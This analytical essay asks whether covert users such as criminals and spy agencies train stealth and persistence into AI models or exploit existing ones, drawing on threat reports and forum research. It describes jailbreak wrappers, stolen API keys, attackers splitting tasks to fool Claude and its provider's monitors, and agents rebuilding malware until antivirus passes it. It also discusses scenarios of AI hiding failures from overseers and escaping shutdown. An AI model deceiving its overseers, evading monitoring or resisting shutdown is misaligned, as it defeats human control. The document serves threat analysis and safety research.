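# Covert users of AI: do criminals and spies train new abilities into models or exploit existing ones?

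## What is the argument, and what would make it true?

Covert users of AI are criminal groups, intelligence services, and contractors for either, who hide who they are or what they are after while using it. They increasingly hand work to AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Two abilities matter a great deal for breaking into computer networks: stealth, which means staying unnoticed, and persistence, which means keeping access after the victim reboots a machine, changes passwords or starts to clean up.

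The worry is that demand for such agents might affect AI in general. Ordinary customers, who want agents to write code or handle paperwork, have little reason to pay extra for one that hides, but spies and thieves do. If their money reached the few companies that train frontier models (the most capable general models at a given time), those companies might train stealth and persistence into them. A misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers never intended, could later use those skills against the people running it.

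The reply is that covert users exploit abilities that models already have. They use prompts to get around a model's refusals, steal somebody's account, or download a model with public weights and adjust it slightly, and none of this funds new training at the frontier.

### Who has made each case

Parts of the worry have been in print since at least 2023, when *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* set tests for "autonomous replication and adaptation". This includes an AI system's ability to make money on its own, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and spend it on more computing power. The paper said these abilities could amplify both systems that people deploy to do harm and systems that do harm because their alignment has failed. It added that malicious actors might fine-tune a model to get closer to the limits of its underlying capabilities. The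 word "underlying" implies that fine-tuning would draw out abilities the model already had from general training.

Three years later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguished the two dangers. People may deliberately release AI worms, which are self-spreading malware with an agent inside, or an agent may replicate on its own initiative. The paper argues that states and criminals both have incentives to release worms, for example to evade sanctions or to keep control of compromised infrastructure while defenders respond. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House also promised, as Just Security reported, to rapidly adopt AI agents to defend and disrupt networks. But wanting to deploy such agents is not the same as paying a frontier developer to train for them, and the worry depends on that payment or something with the same effect.

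*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), comes closest to that story. Its leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, does more and more cyber work for the Defense Department from late 2026. But the order of events favours the view that such users exploit existing abilities. OpenBrain's model becomes good at hacking about a year before those contracts grow, as a by-product of learning to code and browse the web, and China's intelligence services get their best model by stealing OpenBrain's weights. The scenario is fiction, so it shows only how some informed forecasters expected these developments to be related.

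The closest thing to an official statement of the opposing view is *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a May 2025 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre judged that in the near term only highly capable states would have the investment, training data and expertise to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. It judged that most other groups were "almost certain" to use or repurpose commercial and open-source models, and that skilled criminals would probably focus on getting around safeguards and selling the result as a service.

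Part of that assessment may become outdated. The centre called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. By June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) were warning in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months. But better models do not by themselves change whether covert users train new abilities into models or use existing ones, and if anything they make using existing ones more attractive.

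The academic case is fuller for criminals. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Most of the adoption they found was of mainstream, legitimate products, and they argue that the underground lacks the money, skills and organisation for frontier research. They explicitly contrast this with scenarios in which AI systems break loose and use hacking tools to seize infrastructure. They left out states and serious organised crime, which is a large omission for this question because those actors are the most able to pay for training.

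### The reply in four steps

No author appears to have put these pieces together as one argument, so the version here is a reconstruction.

1. Covert users mostly use existing models.
2. They get stealth and persistence from prompts and from scaffolds, the software around a model (tools, memory, instructions, other agents) that lets it carry out long tasks.
3. Their use sends no training signal to frontier developers. A training signal is anything that changes what a developer trains a model to do, such as money, data, tasks or rewards.
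4. The actors who do train models are few, or they train for something else.

The conclusion is that covert demand does not train stealth and persistence into frontier models. This does not imply that frontier models will lack these skills.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Even if every criminal used stock models, covert demand could still affect frontier models if a developer trained on those users' sessions, signed a contract with an intelligence agency, or built new training tasks after seeing how people misused its product. Conversely, if a ministry secretly trained its own stealthy model, frontier models elsewhere would not change unless the ministry's model was itself at the frontier or its weights or outputs got out. Counting users can mislead for the same reason. Ten thousand fraudsters with stolen accounts may have no effect on training, while one defence contract could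 pay for a whole suite of training tasks, so we can infer very little about money from the "mostly" in premise 1.

Premise 2 is hard to reconcile with the stronger conclusion. A prompt adds no lasting ability to a model and mostly draws on abilities it already has. A scaffold adds tools and memory, and with enough retries and a malware scanner to test against, a model will complete tasks it would have failed alone. But the model still has to be able to work out what to change when the scanner flags its code. So if a spy can get working evasion with little more than a request, the model could already produce it. Premise 2 and the stronger conclusion can both hold only if the stealth comes almost entirely from the scaffold.

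The stronger conclusion also needs a premise beyond the four: that these skills have no other source. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, assumed otherwise, at least for hacking. He projected hacking ability from how much AI speeds up AI research, and did not include buyers of stealth in the calculation.

There is some evidence that the stronger conclusion was true in mid-2026. In a progress report that June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, found that agents were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth and modelling an adversary. The finding was based partly on eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. However, a shortage of covert customers is only one of several possible causes of this weakness. Another is that stealth may be hard to learn from the tasks developers already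 use.

### How training puts an ability into a model

A model is a large network of numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output. Training means adjusting the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two broad stages of training.

In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model is typically trained to predict the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights slightly whenever it predicts badly. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers choose the data, but they do not individually choose the abilities the model develops.

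Developers then refine the model through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For instance, training a general model on a large body of radiological images makes it better at radiology. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task, a scoring rule rewards or penalises the outcome, and the weights shift to make whatever led to reward more likely. This requires little human marking when a computer can check the answer, as with mathematics and code. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, while earlier gains came mainly from larger models and larger pre-training runs.

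A customer's wishes could affect a model most directly through reinforcement learning. For example, someone could train a model on a practice network with an intrusion detector, and reward it only when it copies out a certain file without setting off an alarm. Over thousands of attempts, moves that avoid detection would become more common. If the reward also required access to survive a reboot, the model would learn persistence as well. Nobody would have to explain evasion to the model, but someone would have to build the practice network, write the scoring rule and pay for the runs. The worry is that covert demand would supply the reason to do so.

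### What a covert user can do to a model

Apart from commissioning such training from a frontier developer, a covert user has roughly five technical options. For this argument, the important difference between them is whose model weights change.

| Route | What the user does | Whose weights change | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, for example with a false pretext | Nobody's | An account, bought or stolen |
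| Scaffold | Surrounds the model with tools, memory, instructions and other agents | Nobody's | Programming skill, or a free framework |
| Light fine-tuning | Trains an existing model a little further on chosen examples | Those of the user's copy | Usually an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, and a modest dataset |
| Distillation | Trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one | Those of the weaker "student" model | Access to the stronger model, and a student to train |
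| Training from scratch | Repeats the whole process from raw data | Those of a new model | For a leading model, hundreds of millions of dollars |

The reply rests mainly on the fact that no user in the table alters the weights that a frontier developer keeps on its own servers and builds its next model from. These users can influence the frontier only indirectly, through revenue, data the developer collects, or the developer's reaction to what it sees.

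The costs also differ widely. Bengio and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which used the reasoning outputs of its large R1 model to fine-tune other models. Fine-tuning one of them reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting that model's pre-training. Hughes and colleagues note that a light fine-tuning technique called low-rank adaptation can run on consumer-grade hardware. It leaves each large table of weights, W, unchanged and learns only a small correction, so that the model computes with W + BA, where B and A are two thin tables. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the correction has rank 8, the user trains about 65,000 numbers instead of the 16.8 million that full retraining would adjust.

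Covert users do take these cheap routes. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found "uncensored" models, which people make by fine-tuning, merging or compressing existing ones, inside hundreds of malicious applications. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that free frameworks such as PentAGI now reproduce much of the scaffolding behind the suspected state espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025. The report also describes an extortion crew that worked for about three weeks using an access key stolen from a victim. Whoever paid for that use was not asking for a stealthier model.

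### Stealth from whom, persistence against what

Stealth and persistence each have two meanings, and the argument comes out differently depending on which is in play.

Covert users want stealth, in the sense of avoiding detection by victims and their security software. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, whose agents checked whether security products were flagging its malware and, if so, rewrote and rebuilt it until they no longer did. Covert users also want persistence in a victim's system. The same group used AI to automate registering its own devices in victims' cloud accounts, which helped it keep its access.

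People who fear misaligned AI worry about two other abilities, stealth towards overseers and persistence of the agent itself. Stealth towards overseers means that an AI hides its conduct or aims from the people who run it. *AI 2027* gives a minor example, in which an early model in rigged demonstrations hides evidence that it failed a task in order to get a better rating. Persistence of the agent itself means that an AI keeps running despite attempts to stop it. A later model in the scenario could, if it escaped, break into AI servers, install copies of itself and carry on from there.

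Spending money on a model's ability to hide from targets does not automatically make it better at hiding from overseers. GTG-20006 had no use for agents that concealed things from it. A spy service wants a tool that its victims cannot see but that it can see clearly itself, and presumably one it can switch off. So even if premise 3 failed and covert demand did shape frontier training, the worry would also require skill at hiding from targets to carry over to hiding from overseers. Some of it plausibly would. Knowing what a monitoring system records, and what it treats as normal, helps in hiding from either group. Knowing how to rebuild a file until antivirus software ignores it seems much less useful against a researcher who is reading the model's reasoning. Even if a model could hide from its overseers, that would not show that it was inclined to. *AI 2027* makes a similar distinction, noting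 that its model's ability to survive on its own does not show that it would want to.

The meanings overlap in two situations, where the worry is most direct. The first is the AI worm. An agent running on the victim's machines is itself the foothold, so a developer who trained it to survive the defenders' clean-up would be training it to resist attempts to stop it. Hardware limits this, since few victims have the specialised infrastructure that, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out, the most capable models may need. The second is the hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can monitor it. Someone who misuses such a model has to get past the developer as well as the victim. An agent that hid its work from the developer's monitors would be both serving its user and deceiving an overseer.

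## Do criminals and spies train their own models or take existing ones?

Investigators who analyze criminal AI services keep finding models that legitimate companies trained. They disagree about whether covert users prefer the strong models that run on a developer's servers or the somewhat weaker ones that anyone can download. Premise 1 is true either way, but it would be false if many covert users were privately training their own models. The evidence on that is weaker, because most of it comes from places where such users would never show up.

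### How covert users reach a model

The simplest way to misuse an existing model is with an ordinary account and a cover story. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study, draws on prompt logs that attackers left on computers where they ran AI coding tools. Most of the time, the attackers simply claimed to own the target or to have permission, and the model did what they asked. The researchers found no elaborate tricks in the logs.

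Developers ban the accounts they catch, so heavy users need a steady supply of new ones. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two groups linked to China that used automation to maintain their access. One tried a script that signs up for premium accounts and immediately cancels them. The other pooled accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI behind a relay. Abusing free trials covers part of the cost, while pooling splits the cost and makes any one person's traffic harder to identify.

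Other users steal their access. Software connects to a hosted model with an API key, a code that identifies which account to charge, and companies often leave these keys exposed in public code, apps and websites. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell a stolen key or use it to run attacks at the victim's expense and under the victim's name. One French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that the operators of Bissa Scanner, a mass-hacking platform with more than 900 confirmed compromises, searched victims' configuration files for keys to eight AI providers. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent to do the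 hijacking.

Some sellers offer access to existing models. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes one who offered accounts from the programmes that give vetted security professionals AI models that refuse fewer requests. The seller raised the starting price of $140 to $600, citing high demand, and also advertised API keys at 80% below the official price. ReliaQuest, a security company, could not verify that the goods were real. Anthropic caught a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, selling cheap access to Claude while secretly passing customers' requests to a different model and stealing their logins, so some covert users evidently do not know whose model they are using.

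Anthropic also describes GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking actor with a history of breaking into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, which sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. It then stole working keys from one AI vendor and attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen ways to do so, and all of them failed. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it tried to train a model of its own.

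A covert user can also download an open-weight model and run it privately, which leaves no account to ban and no logs for a provider to read. Or they can subscribe to a service built for criminals.

### From WormGPT to Xanthorox

Sellers of these subscription services often claim to have built their own model. WormGPT, the first service to become famous, opened in March 2023, according to Ciancaglini and Sancho in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a review of the market at the end of 2025. Its creator closed it that August, but others reused the name. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that the later versions analysts examined share no code with the original. They are often wrappers, meaning interfaces that pass the customer's request to another company's model along with hidden instructions to ignore its usual limits. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals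 are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* (2025) covered two such products. One, on sale from February 2025, ran on Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

FraudGPT appeared in mid-2023 and sold for a few hundred dollars a month. Rapid7 reports that it also moved from standalone models towards wrappers around jailbroken commercial ones. So if criminals ever ran their own models, the market has since moved away from doing so.

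The sellers of Xanthorox made the boldest claim. They charged $300 a month for what they called a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that could write malware and phishing campaigns. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the service ran on several commercial AI products, including Google's own Gemini, joined together with free open-source tools. Google shut down the accounts involved. Ciancaglini and Sancho had also traced the service to mainstream models, though they describe it as a fine-tuned Gemini. If they are right, its operator did some training, but on top of a model Google had built.

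Kriminal, a newer service, used other companies' models, though it promised buyers that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* showed that the code of Kriminal's website named its suppliers. Grok answered most requests, and Claude, Mistral and Llama models handled special jobs.

Leaked source code exposed the product that offered the least. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on research by the security firm Positive Technologies and ITMO University, says the service was an open Mistral model instructed to act as an AI without limits. It answered from public articles about security. The advertised automatic scanning and shape-shifting viruses did not exist.

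| Service | Advertised price | What ran underneath | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT copies | $15 or $50 a month for one copy | Grok or Mixtral, a Mistral model, in the versions that researchers examined | ReliaQuest (price), Rapid7 (models) |
| KawaiiGPT | Free | DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2 | Ciancaglini and Sancho |
| Xanthorox | $300 a month | Gemini and other commercial products | Ciancaglini and Sancho (price), Google Threat Intelligence Group (models) |
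| Kriminal | Free, or $12.99 to $99 a month | Mainly Grok, with Claude, Mistral and Llama | ThreatDown |
| The leaked service | $60 to $700 for services of this type | An open Mistral model | Kommersant |

None of these researchers says what percentage of services are wrappers. Rapid7 writes that "most" offerings do not appear to rest on original models. Ciancaglini and Sancho call home-grown models on criminals' own hardware "notably absent". The one exception is Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, in which Meredith Burkart of the security company Halcyon includes "homegrown AI models" among the goods on sale. The article names no example. Xanthorox and Kriminal were both advertised as independent of other companies' models, so an advertisement is weak evidence that a home-grown model exists.

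The wrappers are unsurprising given how little money is involved. Of more than 4,000 people who registered with the leaked service, about 200 paid. If each had paid $700 once, the operator would have taken $140,000. Kriminal claims 2,300 active users, who would bring in about $2.7 million a year if all were on the most expensive plan. Both sums are tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model. One site trading on the WormGPT name says it has raised over $3 million from 147 investors to build an unrestricted model, but Ciancaglini and Sancho are suspicious of the claim. Even if it is true, $3 million might pay for adapting an existing open-weight model but would not pay for training a new one near the frontier.

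### Why most still prefer hosted models

Check Point has published the clearest ranking of access routes. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, released in July, reports that most actors favour jailbroken mainstream models over ones they host themselves. Its *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* reports that use of self-hosted models was growing but still limited, and that some people who ran local models had begun offering to produce forbidden output for others on request. Fine-tuning one's own model came last, and Check Point called it "aspirational".

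Quality is the main reason. People on the forums complained that local models make things up. RAPTOR's developers, who make a legitimate open-source tool for security research, found that commercial models consistently produced exploit code that would compile, at about three cents per vulnerability, while code from locally hosted models was "often broken". Hardware and skill are obstacles too. Forum members put the cost of a good unrestricted local model at $5,000 to $50,000 and the training time at three to twelve months.

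Check Point's digest includes the opinion of a seller of hacking tools who also offers services for getting past security software. The seller had looked into running models locally and concluded that it was "more of a burden than something productive", while commercial models remained useful despite their restrictions. If covert demand led anyone in the underground to train models for stealth, someone who makes a living from evasion would be a likely candidate.

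ReliaQuest found members of a Russian-language forum asking why nobody had built a capable "AI hacker". They answered that it would need a far longer working memory than current models have, would still hallucinate, and would cost more than most criminals could afford. Forum users seem instead to wait for the next release from a big developer. *Dark AI* (2026), by the Russian security firm BI.ZONE, analysed more than 7,400 underground posts about AI and found that over 77% concerned getting round the restrictions in public models. Discussion of the subject jumped between December 2025 and January 2026, which BI.ZONE attributes to the release of Grok 4.1, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models in the preceding weeks.

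Some of the quality gap comes from poor choices. One forum user in Check Point's digest was running uncensored variants of models from 2023, although much better open-weight models had long been free to download. A criminal who kept up with new releases would have had fewer complaints about quality.

### Signs of a move to open weights

ReliaQuest agrees with Check Point that few criminals are building models but, unlike Check Point, thinks their lasting preference is shifting towards uncensored open-weight models, such as versions of Qwen and Mistral. These are less capable than frontier models, but they behave predictably and run in private, and no company can cut off access in the middle of a job. One forum user complained that the censorship in GPT models grew stronger with every update. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a subscription service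 whose sellers present it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude.

People may recommend one model on forums and use another in an attack, which could explain much of the disagreement. The large operations on record relied on commercial models. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies, using Anthropic's Claude Code for the intrusion and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. Researchers later recovered the attacker's servers and counted 1,088 prompts, which led the AI to execute 5,317 commands.

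Experienced actors also use different models for different tasks. EvilTokens, a phishing service that Check Point examined, drafted fraudulent emails with open-weight Llama models on Groq, a commercial hosting company. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini only to translate stolen emails, a task that looks innocent to a provider monitoring for misuse. The operator also doesn't need to own graphics chips, because it rents the open-weight models by the request.

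The quality of open-weight models is also becoming less of a problem. According to Kommersant, the Positive Technologies researchers estimate that open-weight models catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks in 5 to 13 months. In July 2026 Axios reported that open-weight models were approaching the hacking skills of the leading American models. But Aaron Walton of the security company Expel told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models require expertise and computing power.

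The supply of unrestricted models is large. ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026) counted 6,644 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that their publishers label as free of restrictions, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. Hobbyists, researchers and automated systems download such models too, so the download figure shows how easy they are to get but is weak evidence of how many criminals use them.

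If covert users do move to open weights, premise 1 becomes stronger in one respect, because someone who can get today's frontier hacking skills for free within about a year, on a machine nobody monitors, has less reason to pay for training. But they would also have weights they can alter, and far fewer people would see them do it.

### Did misuse reveal any new ability?

In October 2025 there was little sign of attacks that stock models could not support, which one might expect to see if covert users had been training special models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported no evidence of new tactics, or that its models had given attackers "novel offensive capabilities". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published four months later, dealt mainly with scams and propaganda. In one Russian-linked operation, a user generated seven posts with a single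 prompt. The most popular drew over 150,000 views and the least popular 57, and OpenAI thought the accounts' follower counts were the more likely explanation for the difference.

In February 2026 Google likewise reported no breakthrough by state hackers. In May it reported that criminals had a working exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Google was highly confident that they had used AI to find the flaw and build the exploit, the first such case it had reported. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, but the attacker first needed a valid password. By September Anthropic had caught a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, whose automated workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network devices in one month.

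OpenAI's October 2025 finding therefore no longer describes what AI does for attackers. The new flaws were real, and one person could now do the work of a team. But Anthropic concluded that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used its ordinary Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable ones. So attackers gained a good deal in 2026 without training models or using the best ones on the market.

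Google's case is less certain because Google did not identify the model. It inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which included textbook formatting and an invented severity score, and it did not believe the model was Gemini. These features are typical of mainstream language models, but they don't prove that the criminals used one without modifying it.

### How far to trust the record

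A provider's threat report contains only people who used that provider's models, so every case in it counts in favour of premise 1. This seriously limits the reports as evidence, because a group that trained its own model could be active for years without appearing in any report from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. For the same reason, the reports make hosted models look more popular than self-hosted ones. Anthropic publishes its most notable cases, which slightly offsets this bias by including more capable actors, who are the most likely to be able to train a model, but all of them are still Claude users.

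Forum research is also biased towards premise 1, for a different reason. Check Point acknowledges that most of the people it sees on forums use chatbots like search engines, and that skilled actors leave far fewer traces there. The underground posts that Hughes and colleagues studied have the same weakness. A sample full of beginners will include almost nobody who could train a model, even if experts are training them.

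There is some evidence, though, that even experts use off-the-shelf tools. Check Point at first thought that VoidLink, a sophisticated set of tools for controlling hacked Linux machines, was months of work by a coordinated team. The developer, who had deep security knowledge and the discipline to run a large project, then made mistakes that exposed the planning files. These showed that one person had written more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week with a commercial AI coding product from ByteDance.

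Security companies have a reason to exaggerate because they have products to sell. In its announcement, ThreatDown gives organisations about six months to prepare for a new generation of AI attacks and recommends round-the-clock monitoring, which it provides. On premise 1, however, this bias probably works in the opposite direction from the others, because criminals with a powerful secret model of their own would make a more frightening story than criminals reselling Grok. Several vendors nonetheless reported the reselling, and Google even reported that its own product was powering Xanthorox. Criminal sellers' boasts also make home-made models seem more common than they are. The analyses of individual services are the easiest part of the record to check, since they rest on website code and leaked source files that other researchers can examine. But they cover only services that somebody put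 on sale, and a group that trained a model for its own use would have no reason to advertise it.

The most careful actors are the hardest to account for. Check Point notes that every operation in its spring digest came to light through an attacker's mistake or a provider's monitoring, and none through the victim's own defences. The logs that Talos collected have a similar bias. They come from neither providers nor forums, but they too come from people who made mistakes, and they are mostly a by-product of cloud-based tools, so a home-made model would seldom appear among them. Both samples may therefore make premise 1 look stronger than it is, and nobody can estimate from the samples alone by how much.

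There is still a separate reason to believe premise 1 about criminals. The market's known revenues would not pay for a frontier model, and jailbreaks and stolen keys work well enough that few criminals need one. But criminals can afford light fine-tuning, and a small amount of it could easily go unnoticed.

The argument from money does not apply to a well-funded state. OpenAI's February 2026 report shows how little a provider may see of such a state's AI use. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without its help. The wider programme involved hundreds of staff and ran Chinese open-weight models on its own machines. OpenAI learned about those models because the same user repeatedly asked ChatGPT to polish the programme's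 status reports.

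## How do they get stealth and persistence from models not trained for them?

Most of the hackers Anthropic catches using its models want help with hiding. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that 84.4% of the users had turned to Claude for defence evasion, the security industry's term for avoiding detection. Demand for stealth is therefore high, but these users got their help from models on general sale.

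The researchers kept only the 832 banned accounts with enough detail to match the user's activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. They summarised what each user did with Claude and matched the summaries to the catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations. The sample is not random, and a long, detailed record is more likely to include at least one attempt at evasion, so the figure for all accounts Anthropic banned in the period is probably lower than 84.4%. The figure also includes attempts whether or not they got past security software.

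About 65% of the 832 users had Claude help disguise files or code, and 55% had it help weaken or switch off security software. Far fewer used it after breaking in, with only 54 (6.5%) using it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Most users apparently wanted hard-to-detect tools and relied on their own skill or conventional software to stay unnoticed afterwards.

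Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 that adds up the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise, but they also saw more people with low or middling skills using Claude in live operations. Users with the highest and lowest scores asked for evasion about equally often, so it did not distinguish the dangerous ones. Persistence did to some extent, since web shells, small scripts that let an intruder keep sending commands to a hacked server, were three to five times more common among the highest-risk users than in the whole group.

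Counting techniques did not single out the most dangerous actor either. GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, got the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. The median user had 16, and several low-risk users had more than 30. Across all accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores. Guru and colleagues argue that GTG-1002 was so dangerous because it linked its techniques so that an agent could move from one to the next by itself, which ATT&CK had no entry for. The explanation is plausible, but it rests largely on one case, which Anthropic had already publicised as the first of its kind before it published the score.

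### What models do when nobody tells them to hide

Models are not very discreet by default. In *StealthBench*, Dawson and Wood (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 14 hacking tasks based on mistakes they had seen agents make in real security testing. Each task had a careful solution and a careless one. In one, an agent could prove it had administrator access either by reading data or by making destructive changes to a live system. The prompt did not mention stealth, and three other models judged by majority vote whether the agent had been discreet. Each model tried each task five times, and none both solved the task and stayed discreet in more than 54% of its runs.

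This result somewhat understates how stealthy the models can be. A model that failed to solve a task also lost the point, and some of the mistakes, such as deleting live data, have as much to do with recklessness as with detection. Users who ask for stealth would presumably get more of it, although Dawson and Wood report that agents made these mistakes in real work even after being explicitly told not to. They hypothesise that training rewards a model for finding a flaw without penalising the traces it leaves, though prompts and scaffolds could also explain the results. Their hypothesis would fit the view that nobody has been training models for stealth.

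Agents also do much worse when somebody is looking for them. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent attack a series of practice networks. Its success rate ranged from 41% to 100%, but fell to between 0% and 55% when they added AI agents as defenders. The defenders fixed weaknesses as well as watching for intruders, so poor stealth explains only part of the drop.

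Covert users who want reliable stealth therefore have to add something to the model. The groups with the best-documented methods added it through scaffolds.

### What GTG-1002 built around Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes GTG-1002 to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

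The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside its own framework. The framework divided each attack into small jobs, assigned them to copies of Claude, tracked the attack's progress, and connected Claude to ordinary open-source security tools. Claude mapped networks, wrote exploit code, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Humans picked the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of what data to take. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes.

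Much of the stealth in this case was directed at Claude and Anthropic. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies, and the framework split the attacks into tasks that each looked harmless. This stealth came from the operators and their software, and Claude hid nothing from Anthropic on its own initiative.

Less is known about how the group hid from its victims. MITRE's catalogue entry for the campaign, which draws on Anthropic's public account, doesn't list disguising files or disabling security software. The group probably did use some evasion, since Guru and colleagues found techniques from 13 of ATT&CK's 14 categories, but evasion was evidently not what made the campaign unusual.

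Persistence in victims' systems is better documented. While extracting one database, Claude created a backdoor account, and the group appears to have passed its continuing access on to other teams. The framework also saved detailed notes so that a campaign could resume days later without anyone reconstructing what had happened. These notes gave Claude no means of resisting a shutdown, and Anthropic cut the group off by banning its accounts.

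### Doubts about the GTG-1002 report

Some security experts were sceptical of Anthropic's claims about the campaign. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others look for the same intruder. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but said outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had really accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done.

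Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team, repeated this under oath in December 2025, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He also told Congress that Claude had frequently made things up, including credentials. He said the attack still needed a human at several points and had produced no fundamentally new techniques. Private sharing answers part of Beaumont's complaint, but the public still cannot check the 80% to 90% figure.

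These doubts matter less than they might seem to for premise 2, the claim that covert users get stealth and persistence from prompts and scaffolds. If Beaumont is right that everything was off-the-shelf, the group had even less need for a specially trained model. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and that humans did it. He also thought the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. A well-resourced group evidently put its effort into software around the model.

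Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose developer was likely to catch them when they could build something in-house. She suspected that they wanted attention. If so, the case is weak evidence of what a state does when it is seriously trying to hide. A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the job and the group accepted the risk. GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, later took the same risk in a campaign that looks nothing like an attempt to get attention.

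### Malware that agents rebuild until it passes

GTG-20006 is the clearest example of stealth that comes from the scaffold around a model. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking operation. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in drone technology.

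The agents that rebuilt the group's malware relied on Claude's skill at reading and rewriting code. The scaffold monitored the security products and passed their verdicts back to Claude, repeating the process until a version evaded them, then prepared that version for use. The human operator stepped in mainly to revise the workflows' written instructions.

This is a lot like reinforcement learning, except that the verdicts changed the malware while Claude's weights stayed the same. The group didn't need a model that was generally good at evading security software, because it could test each program against the products it wanted to get past.

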